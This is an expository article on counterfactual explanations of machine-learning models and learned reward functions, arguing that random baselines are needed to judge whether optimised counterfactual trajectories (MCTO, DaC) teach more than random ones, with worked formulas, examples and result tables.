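# Random baselines as controls for counterfactual explanation methods

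## Counterfactual explanations and the purpose of a random control

A counterfactual explanation explains a computer model's output by showing how it would have differed if the input had been different. It compares the original input and output with an altered input and the model's output for that input. In the usual example, a bank rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, based on its model's output, and tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000.

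In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They argued that an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again. A counterfactual explanation lets the applicant do this without following the inner workings of the model, which in a modern neural network may involve millions of connected variables.

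Many altered inputs would reverse the bank's decision. An income of £2 million would presumably do so, but knowing this would not help the applicant much. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that produces the other outcome. Later researchers have added requirements and written many algorithms to search for counterfactuals that meet them. One way to test whether this searching makes explanations more useful is to include a random baseline, a comparison condition in which explanations are chosen at random, without optimisation.

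### The search for a close counterfactual

Let $f_w$ be a trained model with weights $w$, $x_i$ the original input, $y'$ the output one would like to see and $x'$ the altered input. Wachter and colleagues find $x'$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

The first term grows as the model's output for $x'$ moves away from the target $y'$, and the second is the distance between the altered input and the original. The algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit the data. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for missing the target. The procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Because this search can get stuck in a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it several times, using randomness only to choose the starting values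 of $x'$, and keep the best result.

The role of $\lambda$ differs between papers. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023) write the same idea as $\ell(M(x'),t) + \lambda h(x')$, where $M$ is the model, $t$ the target, $\ell$ the loss for missing it and $h$ the cost of the change. A larger $\lambda$ favours small changes in their version, but favours hitting the target in the 2017 version.

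The distance $d$ needs a definition too. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, after dividing each by the median absolute deviation of that feature, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If incomes had a median absolute deviation of £10,000, raising the applicant's income by £15,000 would add 1.5 to the distance. Keeping this distance small also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to communicate.

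The choice of distance measure has large effects. In one test, Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to equal the overall average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, a plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the values were 3.5 and 33.1. Both searches followed their formulas correctly, but the first result is impossible because a grade average cannot be negative.

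Later work has mostly added terms to the formula. Altmeyer and colleagues list several, including plausibility, diversity among the counterfactuals, restriction to changes a person can make, and consistency with the causal links between features.

### Learned reward functions

The same technique can explain a model that scores behaviour. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. The agent is in a state, which is the information that describes its situation. It chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that the reward function assigns to the action taken in that state (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities over the actions in each state. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward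 as possible over time. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the agent goes through, and a partial trajectory is a stretch of that sequence.

A programmer can write down the reward function for a board game, but good driving is much harder to specify, so researchers often fit a reward function to human data instead. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the function from expert demonstrations, and preference-based methods infer it from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. An agent trained on a learned reward function will pursue whatever that function happens to reward.

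A learned reward function may differ from what people wanted. Wehner (2023) names two causes in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*: many reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, and the algorithm may assume more rationality than the expert has. Suppose the car drives calmly down the middle of its lane in every demonstration. A reward for steady steering and a reward for keeping away from oncoming traffic both fit these demonstrations. The two rewards favor different actions only when something lies in the road.

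Errors in a learned reward function are hard to check for. People learn a reward function because they cannot write down the true one, so they have nothing to compare it with. They can train an agent on the learned function and watch how it behaves, but a failure may come from the training rather than the reward. Researchers therefore want to inspect the function itself, which is difficult when it is a large neural network.

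Developers of language models face a version of this problem when they train reward models on human preferences and use the scores to shape a chatbot's answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model typically returns a single number without showing which features of the answer produced it, and that it can rely on superficial features. Their method is also counterfactual. They propose a feature that might explain why one answer outscored another, add it to the lower-scoring answer, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and check that the first score rises and the second falls.

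*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) introduced the counterfactual trajectory explanation (CTE) for agents that act over many steps. A CTE pairs an original partial trajectory with a counterfactual one that starts in the same state but continues with different actions, and it shows the average reward of each. Trajectories have two advantages over single altered states. They show how the learned reward function scores plans that take several steps, and they contain only states the agent could actually reach.

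Their introductory example is a car that drives straight on and receives a reward of +4. This number means little on its own, so the explanation adds a second path from the same starting point, on which the car swerves towards the other lane and receives +2. A viewer can now guess that the reward function penalises either swerving or getting close to the other lane, but cannot tell which, because the car did both. A swerve to the opposite side would help to separate the two explanations.

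It is therefore reasonable to choose counterfactuals carefully. Wehner and colleagues search for pairs that score well on six quality criteria, including closeness to the original. But the viewer would also have learned something if random actions, rather than a search, had produced a counterfactual in which the car stopped halfway for a reward of +1.

### What a random control adds

Any correctly labelled example gives information about the function that produced its label. People who predict rewards better after studying twenty optimised counterfactuals have learned from twenty labelled examples and practised the task, so their improvement alone doesn't show how much, if anything, the optimisation contributed.

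An experiment in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) shows why improved accuracy alone is weak evidence that counterfactuals help. Participants saw counterfactuals for single cases, counterfactuals for groups of cases, or the group version with a hint. Accuracy rose significantly from training to test across the three conditions, but the differences between conditions were modest. The paper attributes the small differences partly to a ceiling effect, since participants were accurate from the start. Because every group saw counterfactuals, practice could also account for some of the rise.

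A fuller design has one group that receives no explanations, one that receives explanations drawn at random, and one that receives optimised explanations. In a hypothetical study, each participant sees 100 new pairs of driving paths and says which path in each pair the reward function scores higher, so guessing yields about 50 correct answers.

| What the group studies beforehand | Average number correct |
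|---|---|
| No explanations | 52 |
| 20 explanations with random counterfactuals | 74 |
| 20 explanations with optimised counterfactuals | 78 |

The 22-point gap between random and no explanations measures the value of seeing any labelled examples of this kind. The 4-point gap between optimised and random explanations measures what the search adds, provided the two sets are otherwise alike. Together they make up the 26-point gap between optimised and no explanations, about 85% of which would have been there without any search. A study without the random group would report a rise from 52 to 78, and its readers would naturally credit all of it to the method.

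The gain from optimisation is smaller than the total gain, so it is also harder to establish. Suppose each group has 50 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups is then $\sqrt{10^2/50 + 10^2/50} = 2$ points. The total gain of 26 points is thirteen standard errors, far above the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the 4-point gain from optimisation is two standard errors and barely clears it. An experiment with enough participants to show that explanations help may therefore have far too few to detect the benefit of optimising them.

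However, a random group cannot replace the group without explanations, because a learner may draw the wrong rule from a few odd trajectories and do worse than someone who saw none. If the average scores were 52 with optimised explanations, 45 with random ones and 52 with none, the optimised explanations would beat the random ones by 7 points but would be no better than having no explanations. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) justifies its no-explanation baseline on the grounds that explanations do not always help.

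According to the review in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), most experiments with people have compared counterfactuals with no explanation or with another type of explanation, such as a causal statement or a similar past case. The results are mixed. In one experiment, counterfactuals improved people's predictions of an app's decisions more than causal explanations or no explanations did. In another, neither counterfactuals nor other examples improved people's knowledge of the domain. These comparisons help determine whether to show counterfactuals, but they don't test whether it matters which counterfactuals are shown.

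Random guessing and random explanations are different baselines that are easy to confuse. Wehner reports that neural networks trained on CTEs predicted rewards much better than random guessing would. A guesser has seen no examples, so this comparison measures the value of examples in general. Networks trained on randomly generated CTEs also predicted new CTEs from the same generator very well.

### Criterion scores and usefulness

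The criterion so far has been what the recipient can do afterwards, but many evaluations of counterfactual methods measure properties of the counterfactual itself. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, scores methods on four measures that a computer can calculate without a recipient: how often the method reaches the target prediction, how far the counterfactual lies from the original, what fraction of the features it changes, and how probable it is under a statistical model of the data.

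These scores are useful because a counterfactual that fails to change the output is a poor explanation, and anyone building a search algorithm needs to know that it finds what it was designed to find. But if an algorithm generates many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, that score will nearly always exceed the score of a single random draw. Beating a random baseline on the criterion that the method optimises therefore shows that the optimiser works, but it is weak evidence that anybody learns more from the explanations.

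An example from image recognition is the adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues observe that finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding the closest counterfactual, under a suitable distance measure. The solution scores very well on closeness and on reaching the target class, but a person can barely see what has changed.

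*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard metrics with human ratings. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The correlations between metrics and ratings were generally weak and varied strongly between datasets, and combining more metrics did not reliably improve the prediction of the ratings. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could detect large correlations but would often miss moderate ones. All the counterfactuals also came from one generation method, which may have narrowed their range of quality. The finding counts against using the metrics as a substitute for human judgement, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

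People can rate an explanation highly without understanding the system any better. *ACTER* (2024), which presents a method for generating counterfactual action sequences, tested explanations of car crashes in a simulated highway task. Users rated ACTER's explanations better on every measure of explanation quality, but counterfactual explanations did not help these non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. In an experiment described in *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who received contrastive rules reported understanding a system better than people who received no explanation, but they did not predict its behaviour any better.

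For a learned reward function, prediction seems the more relevant test, since someone who wants to catch a bad reward function must anticipate how it will score behaviour they have not seen. Wehner and colleagues measure how well a neural network trained on each generator's CTEs predicts the rewards of unseen trajectories, and separately how well the generator satisfies the six criteria. On both measures, they compare their two search methods with randomly generated CTEs, which they call a "weak baseline". The learner in these experiments is always a network, which, unlike a person, can weigh dozens of features at once. Wehner and colleagues accept that its success does not prove that the explanations are informative for humans.

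## How the optimised and the random trajectories are generated

Wehner and colleagues compared optimised and random CTEs in the Emergency environment, which Peschl and colleagues developed in 2022. It simulates a burning building as a six-by-six grid containing a player, seven people who need rescuing, several obstacles and a fire extinguisher in the bottom right corner. At each step the player can move to a neighbouring cell, interact with one or stand still. The player rescues a person by interacting with their cell, and uses the extinguisher by standing on it. Each episode lasts 75 steps and starts with the player, people and obstacles in new random positions.

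The true reward function gives +10 for each rescue and +1 for each step on the extinguisher. Rescuing everybody earns 70 points, and a player who manages it in 40 steps can spend most of the other 35 on the extinguisher. The environment takes little compute to simulate, but a learned reward function has to capture both sources of reward and work for layouts that did not occur in training.

In practice people would provide the demonstrations, but Wehner and colleagues used a policy trained on the true reward function as the expert. They recorded 1,000 of its trajectories and fitted a new reward function, $R_\theta$, to them with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains two neural networks against each other. A discriminator, which contains $R_\theta$, learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from imitations, while a new policy, $\pi_\theta$, learns to produce imitations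 that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

The explanations are about $R_\theta$, including any mistakes in it, not the true reward function. Wehner and colleagues describe $R_\theta$ as noisy because it often assigns different rewards to situations that look alike. They ran $\pi_\theta$ for 1,000 further episodes to obtain original trajectories, and each generator then produced one CTE per episode.

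### The parts of a CTE

Formally, a CTE is a pair

$$\{(t_{org}, \bar r_{org}),\ (t_{cf}, \bar r_{cf})\}$$

where $t_{org}$ is a stretch of an original episode, $t_{cf}$ is the counterfactual partial trajectory, and $\bar r_{org}$ and $\bar r_{cf}$ are their average rewards. The shared start state is $s_n$. For a partial trajectory $t$ with $|t|$ steps, the average is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{s \in t} R_\theta(s)$$

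If the score were a total instead of an average, a long trajectory could score higher just because it has more steps. The definition allows the two trajectories to differ in length, but all three generators cut the original trajectory to the length of the counterfactual.

The two trajectories in a pair start from the same state and the environment is deterministic, so the difference between the two averages must come from the difference in actions. To build such a pair, a generator has to reset the environment to an earlier state and continue from there. This is easy with a simulated grid, but Wehner and colleagues note that some environments do not allow it.

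For each episode, a generator must choose where the counterfactual starts, which actions it contains and when it stops. MCTO and DaC use a score called the quality value to help make these choices, while Random makes them by chance.

### The six quality criteria

Wehner and colleagues found nine criteria for good counterfactual explanations in the literature. Three of them need no optimisation here, which leaves six. Wehner explains that a counterfactual made of legal moves cannot break the environment's rules or the causal links between its features. The third criterion, that only certain features may change, does not apply because the generators change actions and not features.

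| Criterion | Quantity | Better when | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | $\lvert \bar r_{org} - \bar r_{cf} \rvert$ | high | A clear difference in reward lets the viewer reason about its cause |
| Proximity | Distance between $t_{org}$ and $t_{cf}$ | low | Similar trajectories are easier to contrast |
| Diversity | Difference from earlier CTEs | high | Each new CTE adds information |
| State importance | $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_n) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_n)$ | high | The counterfactual starts where the choice of action matters |
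| Realisticness | $\bar r_{cf} - \bar r_{org}$ | high | A policy trained on $R_\theta$ could plausibly behave this way |
| Sparsity | $\mathrm{len}(t_{org}) + \mathrm{len}(t_{cf})$ | low | The viewer has fewer steps to compare |

Proximity needs a way to measure the distance between two trajectories. Wehner and colleagues use the modified Hausdorff distance. For every step in trajectory $A$, they find the most similar step in trajectory $B$, and then average these smallest distances:

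$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\mathrm{dist}(a,b)$$

They repeat the calculation from $B$ to $A$ and take the larger of the two results. The distance between single steps is

$$\mathrm{dist}(a,b) = 1.5\,\mathrm{dist}_{player} + 0.5\,\mathrm{dist}_{action} + \mathrm{dist}_{humans}$$

The first term counts the cells between the two player positions, horizontally and vertically. The action term is 0 if the player takes the same action in both steps and 1 otherwise, and the last term measures how far the positions of the unrescued people differ. If the player positions are three cells apart, the actions differ, and the same unrescued people are in the same places, the distance is $1.5 \times 3 + 0.5 = 5$. Wehner and colleagues chose the coefficients by trying several and checking which distances matched their own sense of similarity. Applying the method to another environment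 would require designing a new distance.

Diversity measures how much a new candidate differs from the CTEs that a generator has already produced. One component is the average difference in length between the candidate and the three earlier CTEs closest to it in length. Another is the same average for the starting step. Wehner's version also includes the distance to the most similar earlier start state. The last component is the share of earlier CTEs with the opposite direction, where a counterfactual is upward if it earns more than the original and downward if it earns less. If 30 of 40 earlier counterfactuals were upward, a new downward one scores 30/40, or 0.75, and a new upward one scores 0.25. The main text of the paper describes this component as the share of earlier CTEs with the same direction, which would reward repetition, but the formula in the appendix rewards diversity as intended.

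The formula for State importance contains a similar slip. The criterion is meant to select starting states where the policy strongly favours some actions over others. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. With four actions, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, while four equal probabilities give 1.39. Important states therefore have low entropy, and the criterion should maximise negative entropy, as in the table. Wehner and colleagues write "negative entropy" in words but print $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is the entropy itself. Maximising the printed formula would favour states where the policy spreads its probability most evenly.

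Realisticness uses reward as a stand-in for probability. A policy trained on $R_\theta$ will tend to do what $R_\theta$ rewards, so a counterfactual with a high average reward is supposed to be one that the policy might produce. Subtracting the original's reward corrects for parts of the episode in which high rewards are easy to get. However, the formula does not measure how likely the actions are under the policy.

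Validity and Realisticness are also nearly the same quantity, since Wehner and colleagues define Validity as the absolute value of the signed difference that Realisticness measures. A counterfactual that earns 3 more than the original gains on both criteria, while one that earns 3 less gains just as much on Validity but loses on Realisticness. Unless the weight on Realisticness is zero, the combined score therefore favours counterfactuals that earn more than the original over those that earn less by the same amount.

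### The quality value

The six raw numbers are on different scales. A difference in reward might be 4, a distance 12 and a combined length 20. Wehner and colleagues therefore rescale each criterion to a range from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{NORM}(x) = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

For Proximity and Sparsity the direction is reversed, so that short distances and short trajectories get high values.

The minimum and maximum of most criteria are not known in advance, so Wehner and colleagues estimated them in rounds. They began with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, had MCTO and DaC generate 20 CTEs for a random set of weights, and widened the range whenever a CTE's value fell outside it. They repeated this until the ranges stopped changing, and altered the generators' settings between rounds to produce more extreme values. They did not use Random in this procedure, so some of its CTEs could in principle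 have values outside the estimated range.

Because the lowest and highest values set the scale, a few unusual CTEs can compress the values of all the others. Most trajectories are short but some are very long, so most Sparsity values are close to 1. For Diversity, the earliest CTEs differ greatly from the few before them and stretch the range upwards, while later CTEs, which have hundreds of predecessors, get low values.

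The quality value $\rho$ is the weighted sum of the six normalised criteria $q_i$:

$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \omega_i\,\mathrm{NORM}(q_i)$$

Each weight $\omega_i$ lies between 0 and 1. To test informativeness, Wehner and colleagues picked the weights that had produced the CTEs from which a neural network learned the most.

### Monte Carlo-based Trajectory Optimization

MCTO adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look ahead. In MCTO's tree, each node is a partial counterfactual trajectory and each branch is an action that extends it. An extra action, available at every node, ends the trajectory. Ordinary tree search can collect rewards from the environment along the way, but MCTO can calculate a quality value only once the counterfactual is complete.

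From a given start state, MCTO repeats four operations:

1. *Selection.* The algorithm moves down the tree until it reaches a node with untried actions. At each branching it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + 2C_p\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ at this node, $N(s)$ counts the visits to the node, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the algorithm has tried $a$ there, and $C_p$ is a constant. The square root is large for actions with few trials, so the search does not settle too early on an action that happened to do well once.

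2. *Expansion.* The algorithm adds a new node for one of the untried actions, which it picks at random. To save time, it ignores actions to which the policy gives a probability of 0.003 or less.

3. *Simulation.* It completes the trajectory with uniformly drawn actions, with a 0.35 chance of ending at each step, and calculates the quality value $\rho$ of the result.

4. *Back-propagation.* It uses $\rho$ to update the estimate for every node on the path. The usual way to keep a running average is

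$$Q(t) \leftarrow Q(t) + \frac{1}{N(t)}\bigl(\rho - Q(t)\bigr)$$

   The equation in the paper leaves out the first $Q(t)$ on the right, presumably by mistake.

After ten iterations, MCTO selects the action with the highest estimate. It then runs ten more iterations from the new position to choose the next action, and continues until it chooses to end the trajectory or the episode runs out. This produces one candidate. MCTO repeats the search from every possible start state in the episode and keeps the candidate with the highest quality value.

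There are 70 start states, according to the appendix. If a typical candidate takes three decisions, MCTO calculates the quality value of about $70 \times 3 \times 10 = 2{,}100$ simulated trajectories for every CTE it returns. MCTO completes all of these simulations with uniformly random actions, so it shares much of Random's chance behaviour. It adds a score for each attempt and a rule for using the scores.

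### Deviate and Continue

DaC relies on the policy to produce sensible behaviour and does less searching. Starting from a state in the original episode, it samples actions from $\pi_\theta$ until one leads to a different state from the one that followed in the original. It makes three such deviations in a row, each time comparing the new state with the original's state at the same step. After that it follows the policy, with a 0.55 chance of ending both trajectories at each step.

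Like MCTO, DaC does this from every state in the episode and returns the candidate with the highest quality value. It uses this value only to choose among finished candidates, not to guide how it builds them. Wehner regards the lack of a guided search as a weakness.

### Random

Random draws a start state uniformly at random from the original episode. It then draws actions uniformly, independently of the policy, and at each step ends both trajectories with probability 0.15. The resulting pair is the CTE. Random generates no other candidates and does not use the quality value.

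Wehner and colleagues made one choice in Random's favour. They tried several ending probabilities and kept 0.15 because it gave the highest average quality value, although the averages all lay within 0.04 of each other. Wehner's thesis gives the probability as 0.325 in its description of the method, but the reported lengths fit 0.15 better. Random's trajectories averaged 7.41 steps, and a trajectory would end after an average of 6.7 steps with a probability of 0.15 per step, compared with 3.1 steps with a probability of 0.325.

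### An invented example

Suppose an episode lasts four steps. The player begins in the bottom row, two cells to the left of the extinguisher, and a person is trapped in the cell directly above. Under the policy, the player ignores the person, moves right twice to reach the extinguisher, and stands still for the last two steps. The learned reward function gives 8 for a rescue, 1 for any other step that ends on the extinguisher, and 0 for everything else, so the original trajectory earns 0, 1, 1 and 1.

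This example uses only three criteria to keep the arithmetic short. Validity has a weight of 1, and Realisticness and Sparsity have weights of 0.5 each. Validity ranges from 0 to 10, Realisticness from −10 to 10, and the combined length of the two trajectories from 2 to 22.

MCTO starts with the first state. In one iteration it simulates rescuing the person and ending immediately. This counterfactual has an average reward of 8, against 0 for the original's first step. Its normalised values are 0.8 for Validity, 0.9 for Realisticness and 1 for Sparsity, which give a quality value of $0.8 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.75$. In another iteration, two aimless steps follow the rescue and lower the average reward to 2.67 and the quality value to 0.90. The estimate for the rescue is now the mean of the two quality values, about 1.33. A simulation that walks left and then stands still scores 0.74. After ten iterations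 MCTO commits to the rescue, and after ten more it finds that ending there is better than any continuation. The best counterfactual it finds from the other three start states is a rescue that takes one extra step and scores 1.08, so it returns the one-step rescue.

This only works if the policy gives the rescue a probability above 0.003. Otherwise MCTO would discard the action before trying it, even though a viewer would presumably want to know that the reward function assigns a high value to a rescue the policy almost never attempts.

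DaC also starts with the first state. It samples from the policy until it gets an action other than walking right. Suppose this action is the rescue. DaC must then deviate twice more. Walking right puts the player one cell behind the original. Walking right again puts the player on the extinguisher, as in the original, but the state still differs because the person is now safe. Suppose the trajectory ends here. Its rewards are 8, 0 and 1, which average 3, compared with 0.67 for the original's first three steps, and its quality value is 0.94. A candidate from the second state, in which the player walks up, rescues the person and walks back down, scores 0.86. The last two states are too close to the end for three deviations, so DaC returns the candidate from the first state. It cannot find MCTO's one-step explanation because it always deviates three times.

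Random draws the third state, in which the player is already on the extinguisher. The first random action walks the player into the wall, which leaves the player in place and earns 1. The second walks the player up, which earns 0, and then the trajectory ends.

| Generator | Start | Counterfactual | Average reward of original | Average reward of counterfactual | Quality value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
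| MCTO | Step 1 | Rescue | 0 | 8 | 1.75 |
| DaC | Step 1 | Rescue, right, right | 0.67 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Random | Step 3 | Into the wall, up | 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

The random counterfactual has the lowest score but is still informative. It suggests that leaving the extinguisher reduces reward, which the one-step rescue does not show. It does not suggest that rescues matter, and a single random draw would rarely include a rescue.

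### Scores, running times and lengths

To check whether their algorithms found CTEs with higher quality values, Wehner and colleagues generated 1,000 CTEs with each method. They drew six new weights for every CTE, each uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the result would not depend on one particular weighting.

| | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality value | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
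| Standard deviation of quality value | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Seconds per CTE | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Mean length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Mean start step | 20.96 | 20.45 | 42.58 |

Six weights drawn in this way add up to 3 on average, so a generator that achieved the best normalised value on every criterion would have a mean of about 3. All three generators are far below that, partly because the criteria conflict. Longer and less similar trajectories can produce larger differences in reward, which improves Validity but worsens Sparsity and Proximity.

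The differences between the generators are statistically significant ($p < 10^{-7}$), but MCTO leads Random by only 0.34, about 0.8 standard deviations. Many of Random's CTEs therefore have higher quality values than many of MCTO's, partly because the weights vary between CTEs. MCTO ranks first mainly because of Realisticness. DaC did slightly better than MCTO on Validity and State importance, and both did better than Random on most criteria.

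The search is slow. At the reported speeds, generating 1,000 CTEs takes about four hours with MCTO, an hour and a half with DaC and 40 seconds with Random.

MCTO and DaC counterfactuals also start earlier in the episode than Random's, around step 20 on average, when more people still need rescuing and rewards fluctuate more, which helps Validity and State importance. Random's start steps average 42.58, but a uniform draw from 75 steps should average 37 or 38, and with 1,000 draws the average should rarely be off by more than about 1.5 steps. Either Random did not draw from all steps equally, or some other part of the procedure removed early starts.

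The ranking by quality value was to be expected, because MCTO and DaC keep the best of about 70 candidates, while Random generates only one. Keeping the highest-scoring of N candidates, known as best-of-N selection, raises the average of any score. If a computer gave every candidate a random number between 0 and 1, a single candidate would average 0.5, but the best of 70 would average 0.99. The selected candidates would score much higher than the random ones without being more informative.

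The comparison between MCTO and DaC is more informative about the search itself, since both choose among candidates from all the start states. MCTO's additional lead of 0.12 suggests that guiding the construction of each candidate helps, although it takes nearly three times as much computing time. This lead, too, is only a gain in $\rho$, which combines six properties that earlier researchers considered desirable, using formulas that Wehner and colleagues partly adjusted by eye.

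The check was still necessary. If MCTO's CTEs had scored no higher than Random's, the two sets would not have differed in the quality being tested, and training a learner on each could not have shown whether that quality matters.

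## What a model learned from random and from optimised trajectories

Wehner and colleagues also tested whether CTEs with higher quality values teach a learner more. They call a CTE informative if it helps the learner score unseen trajectories as $R_\theta$ does. In place of a person, the learner was a neural network, which they call a proxy-human model. It serves only to compare ways of generating CTEs and isn't needed for showing CTEs to people.

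They converted each CTE into a list of numbers, trained the network to predict rewards from these numbers, and compared its predictions with the actual rewards of CTEs not used in training.

### From trajectories to features

Wehner and colleagues calculated 46 numbers, called features, for each partial trajectory and gave the network these instead of the grid. The features describe things that a person might suspect of influencing the reward.

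| Subject | Examples of features |
|---|---|
| People in danger | Number rescued, average number still in danger, average distance between them |
| Fire extinguisher | Steps spent on it, average distance from it |
| Actions | Number of times the player walked, interacted or stood still, missed chances to rescue somebody |
| Distance to people | Average distance to the nearest person, steps spent at each distance from 0 to 10 |
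| Position | Average coordinates, steps next to a wall, steps in each quarter of the grid |
| Length | Number of steps |

In the invented example above, DaC's counterfactual was a rescue followed by two steps to the right. Its features would include one rescue, one step on the extinguisher and a length of three, and the network would have to predict its average reward of 3.

The features describe whole trajectories because trajectories differ in length and the network takes a fixed number of inputs. This loses some detail. For instance, the features record how many steps the player spent next to a wall, but not which steps.

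Many of the features overlap, and too many inputs can make it harder to learn from a small number of examples. Wehner checked whether this was a problem by training a linear model on different numbers of features. Its mean squared error on unseen CTEs was 0.469 with ten features, 0.237 with thirty and 0.217 with all 46. Adding the last 16 features still lowered the error slightly, so he kept them all.

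### The two prediction tasks

The network has four layers and receives the features of the original and the counterfactual together. It predicts the average reward of each trajectory in the single task and the difference between the two averages in the contrastive task. Wehner and colleagues included the contrastive task because people learn from counterfactuals partly by comparing them with what happened.

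Let $M_\phi(t)$ be the network's prediction for a partial trajectory $t$, and $R_\theta(t)$ the average reward that the learned reward function gives it. Let $e_{org}$ and $e_{cf}$ be the network's errors on the original and the counterfactual, where an error is $M_\phi(t) - R_\theta(t)$. The losses for one CTE are then

$$L_{single} = e_{org}^2 + e_{cf}^2$$

$$L_{contrastive} = (e_{org} - e_{cf})^2$$

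Suppose the actual averages are 1 and 4 and the network predicts 3 and 6. Both predictions are 2 too high, so the single loss is $4 + 4 = 8$. The contrastive loss is 0 because the actual and predicted differences are both 3.

The contrastive formula calculates the predicted difference by subtracting one single prediction from the other. However, the single and contrastive tasks share only the earlier layers and have separate last layers. Wehner therefore writes the contrastive loss with a direct prediction of the difference, which may not equal the difference between the two single predictions.

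During training, each loss adjusts the last layer for its own task, and a weighted sum of the two adjusts the shared layers. The contrastive loss has three times the weight of the single loss in this sum. Wehner tried ratios from 1/8 to about 40 and found no trend in the results on either task. He takes this as a sign that the two tasks help each other, since both require much the same knowledge.

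### Training and scoring

Wehner and colleagues set aside 200 of each generator's 1,000 CTEs for testing and trained ten networks on the other 800. The ten networks saw the same examples and differed only in their random initial weights. (The general description of the method mentions 30 initialisations, but the description of this experiment mentions ten.)

Each network had two test sets. Its own test set contained the remaining 200 CTEs from the generator that supplied its training data, and the combined test set contained the remaining 200 from each generator, 600 in all. Wehner considers the combined set the fairer comparison. If one generator's CTEs are easier to predict than another's, networks trained on them will do better on their own test set without having learned more about the reward function.

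The score is the Pearson correlation between the network's predictions $p_i$ and the actual values $y_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise in a perfect straight line with the actual values, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Wehner and colleagues chose it because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best. If a network's predictions are always 10 too high, they are still good enough for choosing between behaviours, and the correlation is still 1.

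This reasoning works for the single task but not entirely for the contrastive one. A constant added to every reward cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, so a constant error in the predicted differences is a real mistake. If the actual differences are −1, 1 and 3 and the network predicts 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but the network is wrong about which trajectory scores higher in the first pair. How often the network picked the higher-scoring trajectory would have been a useful second score.

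### Results with the neural network

Wehner and colleagues show the results on the combined test set only as a plot, but Wehner's thesis gives the average correlations. It also gives how far each score fell from the model's own test set to the combined one, so readers can calculate the scores on the models' own test sets.

| Task and test set | MCTO | DaC | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, own | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
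| Contrastive, combined | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Single, own | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Single, combined | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The own-set values for Random require a correction. The thesis gives its drops as 0.64 on the contrastive task and 0.79 on the single task. Adding the single-task drop to the remaining correlation gives $0.31 + 0.79 = 1.10$, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. The two drops are probably in the wrong order. Swapping them gives the 0.94 and 0.95 in the table, which fit Wehner's statement that all three generators reached about 0.95 or more on their own test sets, with no significant differences.

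A network can therefore learn to predict random CTEs about as well as optimised ones if it is trained and tested on the same kind. On the combined set, however, training on random CTEs gives far worse results on both tasks than training on optimised ones.

A network that guessed would have a correlation of about 0. On the single task, Random's correlation of 0.31 is about half of MCTO's 0.60, so roughly half of the improvement over guessing did not depend on any search. On the contrastive task, the share is about a quarter. The shares fall to 27% and 6% if the correlations are squared, which gives the proportion of the variation that the predictions can account for. The shares also depend on the combined set, two thirds of which comes from MCTO and DaC. On all of these measures, optimised CTEs prepared the network better for this test than random ones did.

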